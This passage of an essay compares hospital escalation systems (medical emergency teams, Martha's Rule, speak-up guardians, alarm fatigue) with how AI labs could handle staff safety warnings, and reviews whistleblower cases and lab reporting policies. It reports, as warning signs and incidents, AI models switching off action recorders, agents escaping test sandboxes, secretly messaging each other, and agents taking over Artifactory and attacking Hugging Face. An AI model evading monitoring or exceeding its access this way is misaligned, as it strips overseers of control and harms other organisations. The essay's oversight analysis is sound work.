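MERIT included only 23 hospitals, which differed so much from one another that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, according to *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*. That study found that fewer surgical patients died at one hospital after it introduced a team. Staff there had prepared for 12 months, compared with four in MERIT, and they used their team far more, making 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients compared with 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. These rates slightly overstate the difference in how readily staff called for help, since people recovering from major surgery are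 more likely than the average patient to need emergency care.

MERIT's main outcome may also have hidden some of the benefit. A team that arrives in time will often send the patient to intensive care, which the researchers counted as a bad result. They also counted deaths and cardiac arrests separately, but these are rarer, so detecting a change in them takes even more patients.

Later studies are more encouraging. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) examined admissions to city hospitals in Victoria, Australia, and linked the teams to lower mortality after two years of service. If staff take that long to get used to calling the teams, MERIT's six months were too short. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* cites other research linking such teams to fewer cardiac arrests and deaths.

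None of these studies assigned teams at random, and hospitals may have been getting safer anyway. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that at some of the MERIT hospitals, the share of intensive care patients admitted because of a cardiac arrest tended to fall afterwards, with or without a team. A before-and-after study at one of the hospitals with a team might have credited the team with this improvement. Tobin and Santamaria adjusted for the year of admission, which partly addresses this, but hospitals that set up teams may have been improving in other ways too.

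All 12 hospitals that MERIT assigned to introduce a team still had one in 2007, and five of the other 11 had introduced one by 2005. Their managers evidently thought the teams worthwhile, despite the trial's results. The teams probably help once staff use them often, but the evidence is weaker than their popularity suggests. They can also help a patient only if someone calls them.

### Martha's Rule

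In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills died of sepsis in an English hospital where doctors were treating her for a pancreatic injury from a fall off her bike. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has since introduced Martha's Rule, which gives families a way around a ward team that isn't listening. It has three parts, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*, the health service's guide to it:

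- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.
- Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review.
- Patients, families and carers can request the same review by phoning a number that the hospital advertises.

The first 143 hospital sites began in May 2024. The standard NHS contract requires every trust (a public body that runs NHS hospitals) to have all three parts in place by 31 March 2027. NHS England's core standards also require that the reviewer not be directly responsible for the patient's care, and that whoever raised the concern be told the outcome.

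People had made more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England gives the results of the 16,160 calls made up to May:

| What the review found | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorating, and staff changed the treatment | 2,965 | 18% |
| Patient deteriorating, but no change of treatment | 2,021 | 13% |
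| Another clinical problem, such as a late medicine or test | 4,208 | 26% |
| Poor communication or a problem with discharge plans | 4,107 | 25% |
| Something else | 2,859 | 18% |

Of the patients whose treatment changed, 664 moved to intensive care, another higher level of care or a specialist. The rest stayed on their wards and received, for example, antibiotics or a scan.

In 69% of calls, the patient was not acutely deteriorating. Those calls can still be about real problems, such as medicine that is six hours late or a family that can't find out what is going on, so 69% is not the rate of false alarms.

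The share of calls about deterioration has fallen as more people have used Martha's Rule. It was 41% for calls up to July 2025, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025*, and 31% for calls up to May 2026. The share of all calls that led to a change of treatment barely changed, from 19% to 18%. The comparison is rough because NHS England revised its categories in between, but it suggests that the additional callers found patients who needed different treatment about as often as the early ones had.

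Calls under Martha's Rule are still rare. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, and in March 2026 they received 1,180 calls, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026*. That is fewer than one call per 1,000 admissions, although many wards were still introducing the rule. Healthcare Today reported that seven trusts also tried it in their emergency departments, where they received 69 calls in roughly half a year and handled them without extra clinical staff.

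### Who calls, and what the monitors miss

One caller in seven up to March 2026 was a member of staff. These callers wanted help from outside the ward even though they had medical colleagues around them. Sixty per cent of the 1,937 staff calls concerned a deteriorating patient, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. Staff are better at recognising deterioration, but they may also call only when they are fairly sure. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that Martha's parents saw the staff calls as clear evidence of hierarchy, poor communication and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged".

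Hospital staff already combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high enough score automatically triggers a review. In 82% of the calls about deterioration between June 2025 and May 2026, the score would not have triggered one. After 69% of those calls, staff changed the patient's treatment or moved the patient elsewhere.

This shows that people notice some dangers that a fixed list leaves out. It doesn't mean that scores miss four in five deteriorating patients, because families have no reason to phone when a high score has already brought a doctor to the bedside.

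In 439 calls up to March 2026, the patient's last score had already been high enough to trigger a review. Help may already have been on its way in some of these cases. In others, the monitoring may have worked but nobody responded to it.

Where staff had asked the daily question, it was the reason for 24% of the calls about deterioration, so some people evidently needed to be asked before they mentioned feeling worse.

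### No comparison group

NHS England writes that early evidence suggests the rule is saving lives. That may well be true, but the figures can't establish it because there is no control group of similar patients without the rule. When a reviewer orders antibiotics, for example, nobody knows whether the ward doctor would have ordered them an hour later anyway. NHS England describes the figures as management information and advises caution in comparing the rule with early warning scores.

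If NHS England had drawn lots to decide which hospitals went first in the phased start, researchers could have compared death rates at the early sites with those at hospitals still waiting. Instead, the first sites volunteered, and hospitals that volunteer for a safety programme may already be safer than the rest.

*Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, reports an interim evaluation that studied three trusts closely, surveyed the public and reviewed existing research. Patients, families and staff felt that the rule amplified their voices, but the evaluators found that hospitals needed to do better at telling patients what they had done after a call. People who were isolated, read poorly or faced language barriers had more trouble using the rule. Only 32% of the public knew about it, and most of those had heard of it in the news.

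A larger, three-year evaluation has begun. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* will track death rates, intensive care admissions and other outcomes at all 221 hospital sites. This should show whether outcomes changed when the rule was introduced, though researchers will have to separate its effect from those of other changes hospitals made in the same years.

### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

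The English health service also has Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whose job is to receive concerns from staff. Robert Francis, the barrister who had led the public inquiry into neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital, recommended creating the role in his 2015 review of how the NHS treated whistleblowers. The National Guardian's Office, which has supported and guided the guardians, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that there are now more than 1,300 of them.

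A guardian can be a good person to put in charge of following up a warning, because staff know whom to contact and the guardian can keep asking for an answer. But the organisation still has to solve the problem. A guardian who hears that a ward has too few nurses at night can take this to the directors, whereas a rapid response team can start treating a patient as soon as it arrives.

Staff brought guardians 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018 and 37,770 in the year to March 2026, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). The 2026 total was slightly lower than the previous year's. The share of cases involving patient safety or the quality of care fell from 32% to 17.5%, though their number almost tripled. Far more cases now involve colleagues' attitudes and behaviour, or the safety and wellbeing of staff. A lab with one channel for every kind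 of complaint should expect a similar shift, and would need to count warnings about dangerous models separately to know whether they were increasing.

Guardians also ask people whether they would speak up again. In 2019/20, 85% of those who replied said yes, compared with 76% in 2025/26. The share who said no stayed at about 3%, while "I don't know" rose from 6.5% to 14%. Some of those who didn't know may still have been waiting to see whether anything happened. Guardians received feedback for only about a quarter of cases in 2025/26, so answers from the people who didn't reply could easily change these percentages.

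These figures show that staff use the guardians, but not how often anyone fixed the problems they raised. In 2024/25 the number of cases reached a record, while confidence that organisations would address concerns fell, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025).

### Safe to speak, but not sure of an answer

The best evidence on that confidence comes from the NHS Staff Survey, which has separate questions on whether staff feel safe speaking up and whether they believe their organisation would act. More than 760,000 people completed it in autumn 2025, according to its *National Results*.

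| Kind of concern | Feel safe or secure raising it | Confident the organisation would address it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that concerns them | 60.3% | 47.6% | 12.7 points |
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |

The first row comes from Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* and the second from Patient Safety Learning, a charity that campaigns for safer care. Both figures in the first row were between one and two points lower than in the previous year.

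More staff feel safe raising any concern than are confident that someone would address it, so at least 12.7% feel safe but lack that confidence. The true share is larger if some of the confident staff don't feel safe. For concerns about unsafe clinical practice, the minimum is 15.6%. The obstacle for these people is a sense of futility rather than fear, so promising not to punish them would change little.

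This may be partly because staff don't hear what happened to earlier reports. Thirty-nine per cent did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made after reported errors, near misses and incidents. Patient Safety Learning argued that staff who can't see their organisation acting may be less motivated to report. The survey results don't establish that lack of feedback is a cause, since hospitals that give little feedback may also fix fewer problems.

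The NHS is now reorganising the system. According to its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026), the National Guardian's Office was preparing to close in May 2026 after a government-commissioned review and pass its work to hospitals, NHS England and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services. The guardians will remain. According to a paper from NHSBT, the national blood and transplant service, inspectors will assess whether NHSBT's staff feel safe to raise concerns and whether they trust it to take effective action. An AI lab could ask its own staff the same two questions.

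### What an AI lab could copy

The easiest feature for labs to copy is how little staff need before they can call. A nurse can call about a low blood pressure without knowing what is wrong with the patient. In the same way, the researcher whose model switched off its recorder could call as soon as they noticed it had stopped, without explaining the cause, proposing a solution or getting a manager's approval.

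For this, the lab would need a list of warning signs that everyone had agreed on beforehand. It could begin with four:

- A model switches off a program that records its actions.
- An agent reaches the internet from a test that should have no access to it.
- Agents that should be working alone exchange messages.
- Someone finds an administrator account that nobody authorised.

OpenAI's staff or security tools came across the last three between May and July 2026. If any of these had required a call to a review team, the staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May would not have had to decide whether the exchange was ordinary cheating.

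Hospitals can base their lists on measurements from many patients, some of whom later got worse. Labs have had few serious accidents, so nobody knows which odd behaviours tend to come before one, and a new model may misbehave in a way that no list includes. A lab's list should therefore also include worry as a sufficient reason to call. The hospital calls that early warning scores would have missed are good evidence for this, even though they come from a different field.

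A duty to attend is more demanding because somebody has to be on call. The alert of 27 June showed that a lab would need both a security engineer and a researcher who studies how models misbehave. The team would also need the power to pause a test. If it could only write to the director in charge, it would, like a guardian, have a duty to follow up but no power to stop anything.

Independent reviewers are harder to find in an AI lab than in a hospital. Under Martha's Rule, the reviewer works for the same hospital but isn't responsible for the patient. A lab could likewise choose reviewers who don't work on the model or report to the person releasing it, but many of them would own shares whose value might depend on the release.

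A separate team also helps with only some disagreements. When OpenAI employees wanted to call the Canadian police about a user, a second team applying the same threshold might also have refused. Separation may not even be what makes hospital teams work. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* cites research by Howell and colleagues that linked a system based on the patient's usual doctors and nurses to lower mortality. A lab too small for a separate team might still benefit from requiring its existing team to respond at once.

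NHS England publishes how many calls hospitals receive, who makes them and what follows, including the calls that led to no change in treatment. A lab could publish the same figures for its internal warnings every quarter, along with how long staff waited for an answer. Outsiders would then know how many warnings were raised in total, which they can't learn from the public record of ignored ones. They would still need comparable figures from other labs to interpret that total, and no body like NHS England collects them.

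Labs should also copy the daily question. A test lead could end each day by asking everyone on the team, including contractors, whether the model did anything they didn't expect. Some people who would never phone a review team about an odd result will mention it if asked.

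## How to treat a warning that may be wrong

A lab that asks its staff every day whether anything surprised them will collect a lot of answers. Most will be mistaken, too vague to check, or about something a colleague already knows. Managers still have good reason to respond to every claim, because looking into one usually takes little work and the occasional sound one can prevent a great deal of harm.

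### When a claim is worth checking

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when to issue a warning. They compare the chance of the event with the cost of responding divided by the loss a response would prevent, and warn if the chance is higher. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill each lose an hour's work worth $10, so responding costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. He would be right to give these warnings even if as many as nine in ten were false.

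The villagers can save all the sheep by turning up, but an inquiry at a lab may prevent only some of the harm. The rule for a lab therefore needs one more term. Look into a claim when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the claim is sound, r is the share of the loss that an inquiry could prevent, L is the loss if the claim is sound and nobody acts, and C is the cost of looking.

One researcher's model appeared to switch off its recorder in four of 300 runs. Suppose a colleague could check the cause in five hours, thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is really responsible, and expects that finding out now would prevent half the harm. The check is worthwhile if the harm would set the lab back by more than 5/(0.1 × 0.5), or 100 hours of work. Spoiling a month of one engineer's testing would waste more time than that.

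The value of r falls as time passes. An inquiry into the agents' message board could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had begun on 27 June, but by 14 July it was too late to prevent any of it. Labs should therefore investigate a claim about something happening now before an equally likely claim about next year.

The rule is easy to abuse when L is enormous. If an employee writes that the next model might kill everyone, almost any value of p seems to justify almost any inquiry. A lab can guard against this by asking what an inquiry could find that would let someone reduce the danger. Two weeks spent checking a general complaint that AI is advancing too fast might change nothing, so r is close to zero. If the complaint is that the shutdown command doesn't work on a new cluster, r is close to one. A lab with more worthwhile claims than it has staff time to check should begin with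 those for which p × r × L is largest relative to C.

### A cheap first look

The rule depends on p, but nobody knows p when a claim arrives, and finding out may take weeks. A short initial check gives the lab a better estimate of p before it commits that time. No lab has published figures for its own claims, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose staff raise 200 claims in a year, of which four are sound. Someone spends five hours checking each claim, then sends 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones to a full inquiry, which takes 80 hours per claim.

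- The first looks take 200 × 5 = 1,000 hours.
- On average 3.6 sound claims and 19.6 unsound ones go on to an inquiry, about 23 in all.
- The inquiries take 23.2 × 80 = 1,856 hours.

The total is about 2,900 hours, or the work of fewer than two full-time employees. A full inquiry into every claim would take 16,000 hours, or the work of about nine.

The first look saves time by picking out claims that are more likely to be sound. Before it, a claim has a 2% chance of being sound, so an 80-hour inquiry is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 4,000 hours' worth of harm when the claim is sound. A claim that passes has about a 15% chance, which lowers the threshold to roughly 520 hours.

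Even then, about 85% of the full inquiries, or 20 of the year's 23, will find no danger. The process is working as intended, but a director who sees these results may be tempted to cancel it.

The results change with the assumptions:

| What changes | Full inquiries | Share that find a real danger | Total hours | Sound claims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 15.5% | 2,900 | 3.6 of 4 |
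| Only one claim is sound | 21 | 4.3% | 2,700 | 0.9 of 1 |
| First look passes 30% of unsound claims | 62 | 5.8% | 6,000 | 3.6 of 4 |
| First look passes only half the sound claims | 22 | 9.3% | 2,700 | 2 of 4 |
| Staff raise 1,000 claims, four of them sound | 103 | 3.5% | 13,300 | 3.6 of 4 |

The fourth row is the worrying one because a careless first look that misses half the real dangers takes slightly less time than a good one, so a lab that tracks only hours will think it has become more efficient. Reopening a random sample of rejected claims would show the lab what it is missing.

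Whether the good first look is enough depends on the stakes. It misses about one sound claim every two and a half years. Investigating everything would catch those too, but would take about 33,000 more hours for each one. That is far too much work for preventing a spoilt experiment, but perhaps not for preventing a break-in at another company.

A second person could catch them with less work by spending five hours on every rejected claim. If that person was as accurate as the first, the total would rise to about 5,200 hours and the lab would find 3.96 of the four on average. This works only if the two people make different mistakes, so the second should come from another specialty.

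### Can a lab answer too much?

These figures assume that reviewers examine the 180th claim as carefully as the third. The strongest objection to answering every warning is that they won't. People who hear constant warnings, most of them false, may stop listening, and a lab could then miss a real danger because it had encouraged staff to report every possible one.

Hospitals have this problem with the monitors that track patients' hearts and breathing. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The paper also describes a patient's death at another hospital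 in 2010. The monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate, but nobody on duty remembered hearing it.

This numbing is called alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review by Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, linked it to delayed responses, stress and burnout. The review included only 32 publications, most of which measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires or observation, so the evidence that staff feel numbed is stronger than the evidence of how much harm results.

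Swedish researchers Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* to measure how quickly staff responded. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms within 11 seconds and less serious ones within 132. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took about 21 seconds longer to confirm the less serious alarms, but less than one second longer to confirm the most serious ones. Some of this delay may come from workload, since departments with more alarms also tend to have more patients.

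The Swedish result is mildly reassuring for claims that are plainly serious. But most warnings at an AI lab don't have a severity level, and four odd runs in 300 would probably feel like a less serious alarm. A nurse in the study described the effect as "the boy who cried wolf". A doctor said that when the nurse is away, colleagues may ignore the beeping because each thinks it is somebody else's problem, which is another example of diffusion of responsibility.

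Evidence from weather warnings is more mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. Its surveys, conducted soon after severe storms, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict how residents of the southeastern United States responded.

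Surveys like these can't rule out other differences between counties. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people in Britain to different forecasts in an online game. Over nine rounds, one group received false alarms about 48% of the time and another about 13%. People who had seen more false alarms were willing to pay less for protection when a warning came. But this effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast, and people still took an 80% warning more seriously than a 60% one.

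The cry-wolf effect is probably real, and the objection based on it also has a mathematical basis. Roulston and Smith assumed that villagers respond less often when they hear more false alarms. In the simplest version, the boy cries wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above w, and the villagers respond to a share w of his warnings. Suppose that all probabilities are equally common and that the effort of running up the hill is negligible compared with losing the sheep. The loss avoided is then proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when 3w² = 1, or w is about 0.58. The boy should therefore stay quiet until the chance of a wolf is about 58%, whereas he should warn of even a slight chance if false alarms don't make the villagers less responsive.

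Changing how people listen would achieve more than asking staff to wait until they are sure, although a manager could use this result to argue for waiting. Roulston and Smith also modelled a case in which probable events are rare, as probable dangers are at a lab. When listeners were also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold for warning reduced the expected cost by less than 5%, because there were few confident warnings left to give.

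### Keeping people attentive

A lab that receives 200 staff warnings a year gets fewer than one per working day, while an intensive care unit has 187 audible alarms per bed each day. The lab's automatic monitors are much more likely than its staff to raise so many alerts that people become numb to them, as happens in hospitals. Staff warnings should therefore have a separate queue, where thousands of software alerts can't bury them.

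The first look also protects most listeners from noise, since directors and specialists hear about 23 claims instead of 200. The people who do the first looks still see all 200, so they should take turns, and colleagues could occasionally plant a test claim to check whether they are paying attention.

More warnings don't necessarily mean worse ones. As calls under Martha's Rule increased, the share that led to a change in treatment stayed at about 18%.

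Some noise can be fixed at its source. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A short delay before the alarm sounded would have prevented most of them, though staff would have heard the real ones later. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research by Bi and colleagues, who found that training nurses to adjust alarms to individual patients reduced false alarms and fatigue. If 30 of a lab's 200 claims are about the same unreliable recorder, replacing it will save more time than telling staff to be more selective.

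Stating a probability helps too. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. An engineer could write "I think there's a one in ten chance this is real", which gives the reader a probability to use in the rule.

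It also matters whether listeners learn why an alarm was false. Trainor and colleagues point out that the American weather service has no way of telling the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. The UCL Warning Research Centre advised agencies in a 2023 briefing that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust. In the American town of Carnation, where an emergency siren repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said that next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

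### A chatbot, an image generator and a security memo

Three disputed warnings show why a lab should judge a claim separately from how it handled the claim.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, claimed that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, had become sentient. He had exchanged thousands of messages with it, in which it discussed its rights and personhood. Fortune (2022) reported that Lemoine took his evidence to Google, where vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and responsible innovation lead Jen Gennai rejected it. By the time The Washington Post published his account in June, Google had put him on leave. CNN (2022) reported that Google fired him in July for violating its employment and data security policies.

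The claim was weak because LaMDA would probably have described an inner life whether or not it was sentient. Developers train chatbots on human writing, which is full of people describing their inner lives, so the transcripts did little to raise p. AI researchers agreed almost unanimously that Lemoine was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*).

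Google seems to have handled Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient better than many companies handle good claims. It told Engadget, in *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, that it had reviewed his concerns extensively and found them "wholly unfounded", and that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. This is the company's own account, and the 11 reviews weren't necessarily about sentience. Still, Google had ethicists and technologists examine the claim and told Lemoine the result, so on that evidence its refusal was reasoned. Firing him was a separate decision, which Google based on what he had disclosed, though his colleagues may not have seen it as separate.

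*Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports that Lemoine also called the chatbot racist and biased. This claim was much easier to test, because an engineer could give the chatbot pairs of questions that differed only in a person's ethnicity and compare its answers. Anyone who dismissed it because it came from Lemoine would have rejected a testable claim along with an untestable one.

*Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic now openly study whether AI could be conscious, four years after Lemoine's warning. Lucius Caviola, a Cambridge professor, recalled that everyone had thought Lemoine was crazy. Neuroscientists remain generally sceptical that current models are conscious, and the companies' research doesn't make the LaMDA transcripts better evidence. But the change in attitude suggests that a company can be right to reject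 a claim and still need to return to the question.

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, had much stronger evidence. In November 2023 he began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, and found that it produced violent and sexual images that users hadn't asked for. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. Jones reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and CNBC later reproduced his results.

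Checking the claim that a harmless prompt produced bad images would have taken minutes. If one attempt in twenty produces a bad image, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Once someone had tried the prompt, the remaining questions were how much harm the images did and what to do about them.

Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He wrote that the company had refused to withdraw it. He also said that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked him when he tried to warn the public about a weakness in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission,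 the US consumer protection agency.

Microsoft could reasonably have accepted that the images were real and still kept the tool available while it improved the filters. But it would then have owed Jones an explanation of why that was enough and why it would not change the age rating in the meantime. It replied publicly that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024), but by his account Jones had been using them for months. Microsoft may have given him its reasons privately, since the published reports don't establish what it told him.

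The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, is harder to judge. He wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Aschenbrenner says human resources gave him a formal warning for this. OpenAI fired him in 2024.

People disagree about why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Woo and Palazzolo reported that April, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that he was fired for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner replied that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI alleged the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. NDTV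 quoted him as saying the company had told him explicitly that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal. Both the alleged leak and the memo could have played a part.

Outsiders can't assess the memo properly because they haven't read it. The agents' takeover of Artifactory in 2026 revealed serious weaknesses in OpenAI's security, but it doesn't prove that the memo was right about spies in 2023. OpenAI could have tested the memo's main claim by hiring specialists to try to steal a model, and then told Aschenbrenner how far they got.

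These accounts don't show whether anyone did this, and are almost entirely about what Aschenbrenner had shared and with whom. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the department also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, which thezvi called absurd. This is Aschenbrenner's account. If it is accurate, the department responded to his tone and choice of audience but told him nothing about the company's security.

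A lab can investigate an employee's conduct and that employee's security claim at the same time, but different people should handle the two investigations. Whoever checks the claim should finish even if the employee has left. Otherwise the lab may dismiss the employee without fixing the weakness they reported.

### Repeat claimants and bad faith

Every lab will have somebody who constantly raises concerns and is nearly always wrong. Colleagues will soon stop reading that person's messages. But when sound claims are rare, colleagues can learn little about someone from a run of mistakes. If 2% of an ordinary employee's claims are sound, that employee has an 82% chance of being wrong ten times in a row.

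Suppose a manager thinks a colleague is equally likely to be ordinary in this sense or never right. Ten mistaken claims lower the chance that the colleague is ordinary only from 50% to 45%, and the chance that the next claim is sound from 1% to 0.9%. That drop is too small to justify skipping a five-hour look. Fifty mistakes would lower the chance that the next claim is sound to about 0.5%, and a shorter look might then be enough.

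*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, describes villagers who call a boy an alarmist when no wolf appears, although he had told them the chance of one was only 5%. If that estimate is accurate, there is still a 36% chance that he will give twenty such warnings without a wolf appearing.

If someone repeats an earlier claim instead of raising a new one, and nothing has changed, the lab can reply with a link to its earlier answer and ask what is new. It should look again if there is fresh evidence, or if the first answer dealt with the wrong question. Reports of the same thing from several people also count as fresh evidence, unless they all rely on the same source, such as one chat message.

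Some claims will come from people with bad motives, such as an engineer who wants to delay a rival's release. The motive matters a lot if the claim rests on the engineer's word, but very little if it rests on logs that anyone can open. The motive has no effect on L. A spiteful colleague may even be the first to find a real fault, because they searched harder than anyone else.

The lab should therefore check the claim first and deal with the motive later. It should punish only people who knew their report was false. A rule against "frivolous" or "unconstructive" reports would also frighten honest employees who aren't sure, and the lab most needs to hear from them. Under the example's figures, someone who invents evidence can waste up to 85 hours of colleagues' time, which is annoying but tolerable if it happens occasionally.

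### Closing a claim

Most claims will end in a refusal, so a lab needs to be good at refusing. The person who raised a claim should learn what someone checked, what they found, who decided, and what would change the decision. For the four odd runs, the reply might be:

> I repeated all four runs on Monday, and the recorder crashed each time because the disk was full. It also crashed when I filled the disk with no model running, so I don't think the model caused it. I'm closing this, but we'll reopen it if the recorder ever stops while the disk has free space. I've set up an alert that will notify both of us if that happens. If you think I've tested the wrong thing, the safety lead can ask someone else to look.

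Writing this takes perhaps fifteen minutes, or 50 hours a year for 200 claims, which is less than 2% of the total in the example. The researcher can then point out a mistake in the test, and anyone who sees the recorder stop next year can look up what the lab already knows. The evidence on refusals also suggests that a researcher who gets a considerate explanation is more likely to speak up again.

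The condition for reopening should be something a person or program can observe. "We'll revisit this if circumstances change" is too vague, because nobody will know when it has come true. A person or program also has to check for the condition, as the alert does here. If the lab tolerated a fault because the model always runs with a second recorder, the claim should reopen the day someone removes that recorder. If a claim failed to meet a threshold, as the proposed call to the Canadian police did, it should reopen when the threshold changes.

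Claims that are unclear or already known need different replies. The reply to an unclear claim should list what is missing, such as the time of the run or the name of the model, and whoever first reviews the claim should help find it. Even if the employee can't supply the missing details, the lab still learns where to look.

"We already know about that" is the riskiest reply, because it sounds like an answer even when nobody is working on the problem, and this lets open secrets persist. The reply should name the person working on the problem and the date they expect to finish. If the writer can't find anyone to name, the claim should stay open.

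## Company policies and laws that require an answer

Whether a researcher gets a careful reply shouldn't depend on who their manager is. A written rule can make someone responsible for replying, and AI companies and governments have adopted several such rules since 2024. Most mainly protect the person who speaks up. Fewer set a deadline for answering, and hardly any specify what happens if nobody meets it.

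### Two kinds of concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company rule, for example by committing fraud or bypassing access controls. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It then chooses an investigating team with no conflict of interest and, barring unusual circumstances, updates the person who made the report within 30 days. In cases such as harassment, it may ask 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation whether anyone has retaliated.

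OpenAI sets no deadline for AI safety concerns. Its Compliance team helps ensure "timely consideration" and tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomed the new timelines without mentioning that they cover only misconduct.

OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but an unintended gap in its testing as a safety concern. An engineer who accuses a colleague of deliberately skipping a required test should hear back within two business days, while one who reports that the test doesn't work has no deadline by which to expect a reply, even though the faulty test may be far more dangerous.

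The two reviews also have different aims. A misconduct investigator gathers the facts and determines whether someone broke a rule. For a safety concern, Compliance and the experts it consults check whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, a decision "based on sufficient information". OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance can therefore close a case because the right people are handling it, even if nobody has found out whether the danger is real.

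This makes some sense, since compliance staff can't judge an odd test result themselves. It might even have helped the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring. The executives were clearly the right people to decide, but nobody seems to have checked the monitoring, so Compliance could have asked whether the executives had enough information.

OpenAI intends the formal route mainly for concerns that ordinary discussion isn't resolving, though staff may go to Compliance at any time. It doesn't explain how to tell that discussion has failed, so the researcher who posted about four odd runs on Thursday could reasonably have gone to Compliance the next day or waited a month.

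### What the other labs publish

Anthropic has published a channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that separate, unpublished policies cover other violations. The table compares this channel with OpenAI's two.

| Feature | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety | Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy |
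|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees, contractors and others who work for OpenAI | The same people | Employees, board members and apparently some research partners |
| What counts | Breaking a law or company rule | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Possible breaches of the scaling policy |
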